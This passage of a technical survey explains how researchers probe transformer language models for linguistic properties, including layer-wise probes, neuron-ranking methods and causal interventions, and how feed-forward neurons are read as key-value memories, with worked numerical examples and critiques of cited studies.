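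Fine-tuning on STS-B, RTE or MRPC left linguistic information in the upper layers, while fine-tuning on SST-2, QNLI or MNLI removed much of it. Durrani and colleagues infer that grammar matters more for the first three tasks. However, the other three have by far the largest training sets, with tens or hundreds of thousands of examples compared with a few thousand, so more training could also explain the difference.

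As a check, Durrani and colleagues removed either the top six or the bottom six blocks. RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI fell from 86.4% to 84.4% without the top blocks and to 61.6% without the bottom ones. BERT's fell from 84.0% to 81.2% without the top blocks and to 78.4% without the bottom ones. This fits the idea that linguistic information is concentrated in RoBERTa's lower blocks and more spread out in BERT. It is weak evidence about grammar in particular, since the bottom blocks also do many other things that affect accuracy.

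### Later results on larger models

The accuracy curve in Alammar's table, which rises and then falls, is typical. Graichen and colleagues looked at 56 studies that report where probes for syntax work best, and found that the most common answer was the middle layers. In newer models, however, some grammatical properties do not follow this curve.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT base to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. They used the residual stream after each block to predict every word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, and its base form ("walk" for "walked"). In English, linear probes recovered inflection with roughly 90% to 100% accuracy at every depth, and selectivity was between 40 and 60 points. Accuracy on the base form started high and fell with depth, most steeply in BERT-type models.

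Selectivity for the base form was close to zero, which Li and Subramani take as a sign that the early accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations. A much higher value would be surprising, because the base form and the random labels both depend almost entirely on the word form, so both tasks amount to memorising a list. The control works for inflection because many different words share the same answer.

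Most of these comparisons vary only the layer. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, also compared eight places inside each block, including the feed-forward activations. They tested nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 text-classification tasks. The probes received the average of all token vectors in a text.

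For eight of the nine models, the probe worked best on the normalised vector that enters the feed-forward layer, at 50% to 70% of the model's depth. Probing this vector at 60% depth scored 2.4 points higher on average than probing the final block output. Block outputs at the same depth improved on the final one by at most 1.3 points and sometimes did worse. A study that probes only block outputs can therefore underestimate what a simple probe could recover.

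A probe does better on a feed-forward layer's input, x, than on its neurons, h. The layer computes h from x, so h can't contain any information that is missing from x. The nonlinearity can make a property easier or harder for a linear probe to read. In the vision models that Odonnat and colleagues tested, the feed-forward activations were the best choice in 65% of cases. Their language tasks concerned whole texts, so the ranking may be different for parts of speech.

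### Information that is present but unused

The accuracy of a whole-layer probe is a single number for the whole vector, so it doesn't identify the neurons that matter. Alammar's probe reached 94.6% accuracy on layer 5 of BERT, which could depend on a few dozen neurons or on thousands. The probe's weights offer some clues. Low accuracy also doesn't prove that information is absent, because the layer may encode it in a way that a linear classifier can't detect.

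A bigger problem is that a probe shows what information a layer encodes, while researchers often want to know what the rest of the model uses. In the two-neuron example, a probe can classify every noun correctly from the difference h₁ − h₂. But if both neurons have the same output vector, the next layer receives only their sum:

| | Singular nouns | Plural nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Activations (h₁, h₂) | (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2) | (0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3) |
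| Difference, which the probe can read | 1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, −1 |
| Sum, which the next layer receives | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 5 |

Each singular noun has a plural counterpart with the same sum. Any rule the next layer applies must give both the same label, so it gets one noun in each pair wrong and scores 3 out of 6.

A control task would not expose this, because it tests only whether the probe can memorise words. Probing the layer's output m would expose it, since a probe there can't beat 3 out of 6 either. But information can also reach m and have no effect further on. The full model might still choose the right verb, because the residual stream carries the noun's embedding around the feed-forward layer. An analyst who saw a probe with perfect accuracy and a model that chose the right verb every time could easily and wrongly conclude that the model was using this layer's information about number.

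Real models show a similar gap. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 32 models to recover which word depends on which in a sentence. They checked whether models with better probe scores were also better at identifying the grammatical sentences in BLiMP. Scores from the most widely used of their three probes explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy between models, which was not statistically significant. For subject–verb agreement, the relationship was slightly negative.

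They also checked whether the probe had found the crucial link, such as the one between subject and verb, in individual sentences from difficult parts of BLiMP. The probe's success matched the model's in only 40% to 60% of cases. The one significant correlation across models involved words like "themselves", and a control probe trained on word similarity produced a comparable effect. A particular model may still use the structure that the probe recovers, but these results make probe accuracy a poor guide to how well a model handles grammar. Graichen and colleagues found that 85% of 147 probing studies reported success in recovering syntactic information, but that success rate is weak evidence that models use the information.

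To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to change its activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an early test by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the directions a probe found and measured how much the model's performance changed.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It breaks the probe's direction into features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features. It then ranks the features by how closely they align with the probe and, separately, by how strongly they affect the model's answer. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off features that were on both lists changed the model's answer in up to 27% of cases, compared with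 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones.

The same kind of gap appears with grammatical number. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers of Pythia-70M. They found that only some of the features that mark plural nouns affect the model's choice of verb when altered.

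## Ranking individual neurons for a linguistic property

To find out which of a layer's neurons matter for a linguistic property, researchers score every neuron for it and rank the neurons by score. They then usually check how few of the top-ranked neurons are enough to predict the property.

There are too many possible sets of neurons to check them all. A block of BERT outputs only 768 values, but these can form about 10⁷⁹ different sets of 50. Every ranking method is therefore a shortcut, and different methods can produce quite different lists.

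### Four neurons ranked by hand

The simplest method compares a neuron's average activation for each value of the property. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) proposed it in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* and named it Probeless because it needs no probe. For grammatical number, the analyst averages each neuron's activation over all singular words and, separately, over all plural words. The neuron's score is the absolute difference between the two averages. If a property has more than two values, the analyst adds up the differences for all pairs of values.

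Take the two neurons from the earlier example, with the same six nouns, and add two more.

| | Singular nouns | Plural nouns | Difference of means | Best accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 4 of 6 |
| Neuron 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 4 of 6 |
| Neuron 3 | 0, 3, 9 | 0, 2, 4 | 2 | 4 of 6 |
| Neuron 4 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4 | 6 of 6 |

Ranking by the difference of means puts neuron 3 first and neuron 4 last. Neuron 4 is the only one that separates the nouns on its own, but it ranks last only because its activations are small. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the neuron's activations reverses the order, giving 1.85 for neuron 4, 1.04 for neurons 1 and 2, and 0.65 for neuron 3.

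Some methods ignore scale. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks texts by a neuron's value, here the weighted sum before the nonlinearity. It then scores the neuron by average precision, which is higher when the texts with the concept rank closer to the top. Neuron 4 would get a perfect score, since its three highest values all belong to singular nouns.

A linear probe with a penalty on large weights selects yet another set of neurons. Suppose every singular noun must score at least 1 and every plural noun at most −1, and we want the smallest sum of absolute weights. The solution has a weight of 1 for neuron 1, −1 for neuron 2 and 0 for the other two. Using neuron 4 alone would require a weight of 10, because its closest singular and plural values are only 0.2 apart.

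Even with only six nouns and four neurons, there are three different top choices. Neuron 4 is the right choice for an analyst who wants the best single detector, but neurons 1 and 2 are the right choice for one who wants to know which neurons a probe would combine.

### Ranking by probe weights

Linguistic Correlation Analysis, which Dalvi and colleagues introduced in 2019, ranks neurons by the weights of a linear probe. In their 2020 study, Durrani and colleagues trained the probe to minimise

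L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P_θ(tᵢ | wᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

Here P_θ(tᵢ | wᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag of word i, and θ contains the probe's weights. ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, and ‖θ‖₂² is the sum of their squares. The λ₁ penalty drives many weights to exactly zero and leaves a few specialised neurons. If two neurons carry almost the same information, this penalty may keep one and drop the other, while the λ₂ penalty tends to share the weight between them. Using both penalties is called an elastic net.

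The rest of the procedure has three steps:

1. For each tag, sort the neurons by absolute weight.
2. Take the top neurons for every tag, starting with those that account for a small share of the total weight, and raise the share until the combined list reaches the desired length.
3. Retrain the probe on the top 1% of neurons, then 2%, and so on, until its accuracy is within 0.5 points of the accuracy with all neurons.

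The analyst also has to choose λ₁ and λ₂. Durrani and colleagues tried a grid of values and scored each pair by

S = 0.5(A_t − A_b) − 0.5(A_z − A_l)

A_t and A_b are the probe's accuracies when it keeps only the top or bottom 20% of neurons. A_z is the accuracy of a probe without penalties, and A_l is the accuracy with the current penalties. The formula gives higher scores to settings that produce a wide gap between the top and bottom neurons while reducing overall accuracy only slightly. This is reasonable, but it means a wide gap is partly a result of the tuning.

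### How many neurons four models need

Durrani and colleagues applied this to BERT, XLNet, ELMo and T-ELMo, a transformer version of ELMo. For each model, they joined the embeddings and the output of every transformer block, or every recurrent layer in ELMo, into one long vector. This vector has 9,984 "neurons" in BERT and XLNet (13 layers of 768, counting the embeddings as a layer), 7,168 in T-ELMo and 3,072 in ELMo. It does not include the transformers' feed-forward hidden units.

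The table gives the number and share of neurons that each model needed to come within 0.5 points of full accuracy.

| Task | BERT | XLNet | T-ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic tags | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Chunks | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

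Durrani and colleagues conclude that morphology, represented here by part of speech, takes fewer neurons than syntax. The number of tags can't fully explain this difference. Supertags far outnumber parts of speech, and a list built tag by tag will grow with the number of tags, but chunking has the fewest tags of the four tasks and still needs more than twice as many neurons as part of speech in three of the four models.

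When the researchers allowed a loss of 2 points, BERT needed only 250 neurons for parts of speech and 698 for supertags. The contrast between the two matters more than the exact counts.

Within a task, some tags, such as interjections and the word "to", needed far fewer neurons than others, such as plural proper nouns. XLNet mostly used separate neurons for separate tags, while the other models shared neurons between tags.

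The top neurons for parts of speech and semantic tags were mainly in the lower layers, and those for supertags were in the higher ones. BERT was the exception, with top neurons in every layer, though its last layers still contributed most to supertags. Durrani and colleagues argue that training one probe on all layers at once shows the differences between layers more clearly than probing each layer separately. In T-ELMo, for example, separate probes do almost equally well on layers 1, 2 and 3, whereas the joint ranking clearly favours layer 1. However, neighbouring layers of a transformer share most of what is in the residual stream, so a penalised probe may put most of its weight on one layer even if the next contains nearly the same information.

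Durrani and colleagues also ablated neurons, but only in the probe's input. They kept 20% of the neurons, set the rest to zero and measured the probe's accuracy without retraining it.

| Neurons kept | BERT, part of speech (%) | BERT, supertags (%) | T-ELMo, supertags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Top 20% | 90.2 | 75.1 | 71.3 |
| Random 20% | 28.5 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Bottom 20% | 16.9 | 59.1 | 67.1 |

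The ranking clearly works for parts of speech. For supertags, the top neurons of T-ELMo beat a random selection by only 3 points. Durrani and colleagues attribute this small gap to information spread redundantly across the network. The language model ran normally, so these figures don't show whether it uses the top neurons.

Selectivity rose when the probe used only the selected neurons, from 14.5 to 31.7 for parts of speech in BERT. This suggests that the probe memorised less, although any probe with 400 inputs can memorise less than one with 9,984.

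### The Gaussian probe

Probe weights measure a neuron's usefulness indirectly. A more direct approach is to find the neuron that best predicts the property, then the neuron that helps most in combination with it, and so on. With an ordinary probe, choosing 50 of 768 neurons this way would require training about 38,000 probes for each property.

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, designed a probe that needs training only once. For each value v of a property, such as "plural", they fitted a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to the vectors of all words with that value. Bayes' rule then turns the curves into a classifier:

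P(v | h_C) = p(v) N(h_C; μ_v, Σ_v) / Σ_u p(u) N(h_C; μ_u, Σ_u)

C is the chosen set of neurons, and h_C contains their activations. In this study, h is a word vector, not a feed-forward activation vector. p(v) is how common the value v is, N is the height of the Gaussian curve, μ_v contains the neurons' means, and Σ_v their variances and covariances. The sum in the denominator runs over all values u of the property. Any subset of jointly Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so the analyst can get the probe for a smaller set by deleting the other neurons' entries from μ_v and Σ_v.

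The covariances let the probe use pairs like neurons 1 and 2, whose difference matters. But the search adds one neuron at a time, so it finds such a pair only after adding one of the two neurons for other reasons.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested 36 languages on the final block output of multilingual BERT and on fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. On average, a property such as tense or case needed about 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions and about 10 of fastText's. Two BERT dimensions were enough to separate most English past-tense verbs from present-tense ones. The figure of 35 is consistent with the 400 that Durrani and colleagues needed for parts of speech, because the 35 cover one property in one layer and the 400 cover 44 tags in 13 layers.

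The main measure of success was mutual information, the share of the uncertainty about a property that the chosen dimensions remove. Accuracy had proved misleading. In Latin, the probe was right 65% of the time, but always guessing the most common value would have done as well, and the mutual information was close to zero.

The Gaussian probe assumes that activations follow a bell curve, but real activations often don't. Its estimate of the information in a set of neurons then falls as the search adds neurons, even though extra neurons can't remove information. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) introduced probes without this assumption and found that they far outperformed the Gaussian probe on large sets of neurons.

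### Sparse probing of feed-forward neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) recorded the activations of hidden units after the nonlinearity. They studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and more than 100 yes-or-no features, including parts of speech, verb tense, the language of a text and facts about people.

They used k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most k neurons. They shortlisted the neurons with the largest difference of means, then trained a probe on the shortlist, kept the neurons with the largest weights, retrained it on those, and repeated this until k neurons remained. For small k, they also used an algorithm that provably finds the best set on the shortlist. The shortlist can still leave out good neurons. With activations on their original scale, neuron 4 from the example above would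 be the first left out.

They scored probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that have the feature) and recall (the share of examples with the feature that the probe flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Some features can be detected almost entirely from one neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that are active almost only on French text, on patent documents or on a particular programming language. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting the French neuron of the smallest model to zero raised the model's prediction error on French by 8% and barely changed it on other languages. But a neuron can detect French very well and still have little effect on the model's predictions. In the largest model, removing a French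 neuron raised the error by only 0.2%, presumably because many other neurons have a similar function.

For compound words such as "social security", the probes found many neurons in the early layers that identified a compound almost perfectly in the test data. In ordinary text, however, the same neurons also responded to many different unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues took three neurons from one layer that all responded to "social security" but otherwise had little in common. The sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else, because unrelated phrases rarely activated all three. The researchers regard this as the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

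A probe that scores well on several neurons together but poorly on each alone doesn't prove superposition. A model might detect living female football players by combining one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. It might also detect athletes with a separate neuron for each sport. In both cases a single-neuron probe would do badly, even though every neuron has a clear meaning.

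Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but the trend varied by feature. Programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, while parts of speech and compound words changed little. For some simple features of the text, the smallest models used the fewest neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model has the capacity to split a general feature, such as words in capitals, into separate features for abbreviations, shouting and constants in code. A probe for capitals then needs several neurons instead of one.

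Results also depend on which examples without the feature are used for comparison. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95 when the other examples were random tokens. But titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the rest were section headings. Precision and recall can show early on that a neuron also responds to other things. In the largest model, a neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found by probing for passive verbs had high recall but low precision, because it also responded to neighbouring prepositions and some participles.

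### Neurons for particular languages

In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) looked for language neurons without using a probe. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through several models and computed the share of tokens on which each neuron's activation was above zero. In gated models such as LLaMA-2, they checked only the gate, so a neuron they counted as active can have a positive or negative activation in h.

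Dividing a neuron's shares by their sum gives numbers p′ₖ that add up to 1, one for each language k. The neuron's score is their entropy:

LAPE = −Σₖ p′ₖ log p′ₖ

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens, 5% of English tokens and 5% of Chinese tokens. Normalised to sum to 1, these rates are 0.86, 0.07 and 0.07, and their entropy is 0.51. A neuron active on 60% of tokens in all three languages has an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three languages. Low entropy means that a neuron favours few languages. But a neuron active on 0.6% of French tokens and 0.05% of the others would also score 0.51, though it rarely fires. Tang and colleagues therefore kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and required each to be active often in at least one language. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, this meant on more than 51.5% of that language's tokens.

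They found about 23,000 language-specific neurons in that model, with 5,000 to 6,200 for each language except English, which had only 836. About 7,000 were in the second layer, and layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each.

Setting the Chinese neurons to zero lowered the quality of the model's Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 on a ten-point scale, as judged by GPT-4. Zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. The neurons were less specific for related languages. The score for French answers fell from 4.19 to 2.50 without the French neurons and to 2.57 without the Spanish ones. Raising the activations of the Indonesian neurons to their usual level for Indonesian text increased the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%.

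Later papers criticise the method. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) points out that a neuron's entropy depends on which languages the analyst includes. The paper instead ranks neurons separately for each language and counts a neuron as active only when its activation exceeds a high percentile. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that a low-entropy neuron can still belong to several languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the whole distribution of a neuron's activations across languages and selects neurons whose distributions overlap little.

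A more basic objection is that a neuron that responds more strongly to a language may not be necessary for it. According to *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), Le and Li intervened directly on neurons chosen by entropy and found that they scored close to zero on a measure of language-specific effect. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) uses necessity as the selection criterion, choosing parameters whose removal substantially changes the model's output embedding for text in a language.

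### Separating the ranking from the probe

Studies such as those of Durrani and Torroba Hennigen ranked neurons with a probe, then judged the ranking by how well the same kind of probe did with the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov objected that a strong classifier can make a poor ranking look good, and that even a good ranking of this kind finds neurons that encode a property, which may not be the neurons the model uses.

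To test the first objection, they paired each of three rankings (by probe weights, by the Gaussian probe and by difference of means) with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier. They also tested every ranking in reverse order and added a random one. The data covered 13 grammatical attributes in nine languages, with block outputs from layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT, which made 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

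In almost half of the combinations, each ranking beat the random one, and the random one beat the reversed ones. Many of the others gave strange results. In some, the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even reversed neurons than the linear classifier did with its own top neurons. In others, the Gaussian classifier fitted the data so badly that the linear classifier beat it even with a reversed ranking. An analyst who compared only the two complete methods would have mistaken these differences between classifiers for differences between rankings.

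The Gaussian classifier was usually more accurate but less selective, so memorisation explains part of its success. Its ranking was still the best for small sets of neurons, where even the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. For larger sets, the ranking by probe weights was better.

For the second objection, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top neurons inside the model and looked at which word it then predicted. Setting neurons to zero achieved little. In most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without affecting the output. Moving activations towards another value of the property worked far better. To turn a singular word into a plural one, they changed each selected neuron by

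αₖ × (its plural mean − its singular mean)

where αₖ is larger for neurons higher in the ranking. They counted a success when the model predicted the same base word with a different value of the property, such as "made" for "makes". With the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, this succeeded for 37% of words, whereas zeroing the same neurons never did.

The table shows the success rate in layer 12 at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons changed.

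| | Probe weights | Gaussian probe | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the difference of means is best at finding neurons the model uses, although changing those neurons also caused more unrelated errors. They recommend evaluating rankings separately from classifiers and paying more attention to the information models use.

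However, their own test favours the difference of means. The edit moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its class means, and this ranking selects the neurons with the largest differences, so it produces the biggest edit for a given number of neurons. A fairer test would give every ranking an edit of the same size. Differences in edit size may also partly explain the Gaussian ranking's poor result, but what is easy to probe does differ from what changes the output.

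### Agreement between ranking methods

Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, proposed a way to judge rankings without probes or interventions. Because no one has a list of the correct neurons for a concept, they counted each ranking method's choices as votes and assumed that neurons chosen by many methods are more likely to be informative.

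An initial test confirmed that probe accuracy is a poor measure of how good a neuron ranking is, because random neurons score almost as well as top-ranked ones. On part-of-speech concepts in BERT, a linear classifier reached 92% accuracy with 100 random neurons and 96% with the 100 ranked highest by difference of means.

They then compared six methods. Three rank neurons by the weights of a linear probe trained with an L1 penalty, an L2 penalty or both (the elastic net). The others are the Gaussian probe, the difference of means, and IoU, which divides the number of tokens on which a neuron is highly active and the concept is present by the number on which at least one of these is true.

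The overlap between methods a and b, with lists S_a and S_b of top neurons, is

o(a, b) = |S_a ∩ S_b| / |S_a ∪ S_b|

AvgOverlap is a method's average overlap with the other five. NeuronVote merges the other methods' lists, giving more weight to neurons near the top, and measures the overlap with the merged list. Fan and colleagues used block outputs from BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R and lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons. These are the average scores for parts of speech in BERT:

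| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 penalty | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 penalty | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian probe | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The difference of means also held up best in the last layer. Its NeuronVote score in BERT was 0.550 in layer 6 and 0.515 in layer 12, while the elastic net's fell from 0.544 to 0.391. Fan and colleagues call the difference of means the most reliable method and recommend further study of the Gaussian probe. They also suggest evaluating new methods against a large and varied set of existing ones.

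The paper's main finding, that methods share over 60% of their top neurons, applies only to the closest pairs, such as the difference of means and the elastic net (66%). Average agreement is much lower. Two lists of 50 neurons with an intersection over union of 0.27 share about 21 neurons.

Voting also favours methods that are similar to each other, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. The elastic net is the L1 probe with one extra penalty, so the two unsurprisingly agree on up to 64% of their neurons and raise each other's scores. A method that found a completely different but equally good set would come last. In the four-neuron example, methods sensitive to the scale of activations would outvote the one that picked neuron 4. Agreement shows that a list isn't an accident of one method, but the model may still not use the neurons on it.

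### Ranking neurons by their effect on the output

Several recent methods score a neuron by what happens when it is removed. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) did this for whole concepts in GPT-2 large, which has 184,320 feed-forward neurons. Testing every neuron on every sentence would be slow, so they averaged the model's final-layer vectors over all tokens of 2,000 example sentences and fed this "concept vector" back into the model as if it were a word. They then switched off one neuron at a time and measured the change in the log-probabilities of a list of words typical of the concept. The neurons whose removal causes the largest total change are the concept neurons. The calculation goes straight from the neuron's layer to the output, so it omits the neuron's effects through later layers.

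The tests of the method covered hate speech and gender, not grammar. The gender test used short biographies and checked whether the model gave more probability to masculine or feminine words. Switching off the top "male" neuron cut accuracy on men's biographies from 98% to 69%. Switching off 11 cut it to 5% and raised accuracy on women's biographies to 99%, so the model was choosing feminine words nearly every time. These neurons evidently promote masculine words, which is different from representing a person's gender.

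The hate-speech result is harder to interpret. After Kavuri and colleagues switched off ten neurons, the correct last word of hateful sentences had an average probability of about 0.000005, a quarter of what it would get from a uniform guess among the model's 50,257 tokens. A probability this low suggests that the edit damaged the model's predictions in general, and the test included no harmless sentences that could rule this out. The test also used only ten sentences, all from the set that had produced the concept vector.

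Attribution methods estimate the effects of all neurons at once, without removing them one by one. Arora and colleagues examined the neurons that one such method selected for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They mostly found middle-layer neurons for the noun's number on the subject and the preposition after it. On the last word before the verb, they found neurons in the final layers for the verb's number.

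These estimates are approximate, so some researchers check them by ablation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ranks neurons by attribution for 46 tasks, then tests how removing each task's neurons affects the other 45. Removing neurons mainly harmed tasks from the same domain. Without the language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but could largely still reason. Removing the neurons for physical reasoning led them to write well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions.

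Effects on grammar can also be small. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) compares zeroing selected grammar units with zeroing random ones. Zeroing the selected attention and feed-forward units together lowered accuracy by only about 3%, and the attention units mattered slightly more than the feed-forward units.

Scores for single neurons don't show how neurons work together, which is easier to study in very small groups. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of nine neurons for the plural ending "-s" and another nine for choosing between "there is" and "there are". A group of nine has only 512 subsets, so the researchers could test every subset and measure how far the model's prediction moved from the original. The plural neurons are spread across seven layers. The neurons for "there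 is" and "there are" are each in a different layer, so a ranking confined to one layer could find at most one of them.

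## Describing a neuron by its inputs and outputs

The ranking methods all start from a property and look for neurons that match it. Researchers can also start from a neuron and try to work out what it does, so they don't have to guess the property in advance. They can look at the text that activates the neuron, or at the vector it adds to the residual stream.

### Keys, values and the texts that activate a neuron

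Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, described both sides of a neuron in one framework. They compared a feed-forward layer to a key-value memory, an older network component that stores pairs of vectors. The memory compares its input x with every key kᵢ, turns the results into weights, and returns the weighted sum of the values vᵢ. Side by side, the two computations are

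memory(x) = Σᵢ softmaxᵢ(x · k) vᵢ

feed-forward(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

A neuron's key is its row of W_in and its value is its column of W_out, so the second line is the earlier sum formula with its terms renamed. The two lines differ only in that the first uses softmax, which forces the weights to be positive and add up to 1.

This description follows from algebra alone, so it would also hold for a layer of random weights. The empirical conjectures are that each key detects a pattern in the text so far, and that its value favours the words that usually follow that pattern.

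To test the first conjecture, Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons per layer from a 16-layer model with 65,536 neurons, trained on Wikipedia articles. They computed each sampled neuron's activation on every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest values. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 and labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a shared last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

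For neuron 895 in layer 5, 21 of the 25 prefixes end in the word "press". They include "The player is able to press", "At post-game press" and a sentence about a wrestler's "Gorilla press", so the neuron responds to different meanings of the word. The annotator also marked four prefixes as being about news, three of which end in "press". Three prefixes have no label, and two of those end in "switched". Several of the 25 come from articles about video games, a pattern the annotator did not record.

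The annotators found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the prefixes. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones were more common in layers 10 to 16. For example, one neuron in layer 1 responds to prefixes that end in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responds to text about television shows. A check without annotators supported this difference between layers, since deleting the last token of a prefix changed the activation less in the upper layers.

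Three prefixes out of 25 is a low threshold, though, and only one person annotated each neuron. The study also had no control in which annotators looked for patterns in random prefixes.

For the second conjecture, Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the model's output embeddings, the vectors the model uses to score every word in its vocabulary. This ranks the words for each neuron. They then checked how often the top-ranked word was the one that followed the neuron's strongest prefix. The agreement rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and rose to 3.5% in the layers above.

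A word picked at random from the vocabulary would agree only 0.0004% of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because a few words like "the" make up a large share of any text. Pairing each key with another neuron's value would have been a fairer comparison. The evidence is better for some individual neurons. For one in layer 15, "part" is the top-ranked word, and it followed 92% of the 50 prefixes that activated the neuron most strongly, including one that ends in "owing in large". The near-zero agreement in the lower layers may only mean that the output embeddings are the wrong tool there, because those layers may encode words differently.

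Individual neurons also don't predict much by themselves. A typical prefix activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the top word for the layer's whole output was not the top word of any of its neurons. So even a perfect description of every neuron wouldn't directly give the layer's prediction.

Researchers still use the key-value account. Dai and colleagues build on it in *Knowledge neurons*, their line of work on facts, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it to compare neurons with learned features.

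### The words a neuron promotes

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, concentrated on the output side. Suppose a neuron has activation h and output vector v, and the output embedding of word w is e_w. Adding hv to the residual stream multiplies the unnormalised probability of w by

exp(h × (e_w · v))

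The score e_w · v doesn't depend on the context, so each neuron has a permanent ranking of the vocabulary.

Take, for example, neuron 1090 in layer 6 of the same Wikipedia model. The first five of its top 30 words, out of 267,744, are "front", "ahead", "forward", "preceded" and "Before". The annotator assigned 24 of the 30 to positions and directions, including "rear", "aft" and "northbound", and another three ("Name", "name" and "surname") to naming. "Hind", "chin" and "Etymology" got no label. "Hind" belongs with "rear" and "aft", but the dictionary note beside it described a fish. Geva and colleagues think such difficulties made their figures too low.

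Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neuron's score is 0.5 for "before" and 0 for "dog". An activation of 2 multiplies the odds of "before" against "dog" by e¹, or about 2.7, and an activation of 0 leaves the odds unchanged. This model uses ReLU, so its activations are never negative. In a gated model they can be, and an activation of −2 would divide the odds by about 2.7 and promote the words at the bottom of the neuron's list. An analyst who read only the top of the list would then think the neuron was promoting words that it was suppressing.

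The annotators judged 160 neurons from the Wikipedia model and 120 from GPT-2, and counted a concept if at least four of the top 30 words shared it. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% of the top words belonged to some concept, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. In GPT-2, the figures were 37% and 16%. When the annotators did the same for the outputs of whole layers and ignored punctuation and very common words, the shares were only 19.7% and 11.8%. By this method, single neurons are much easier to interpret than the sum they produce.

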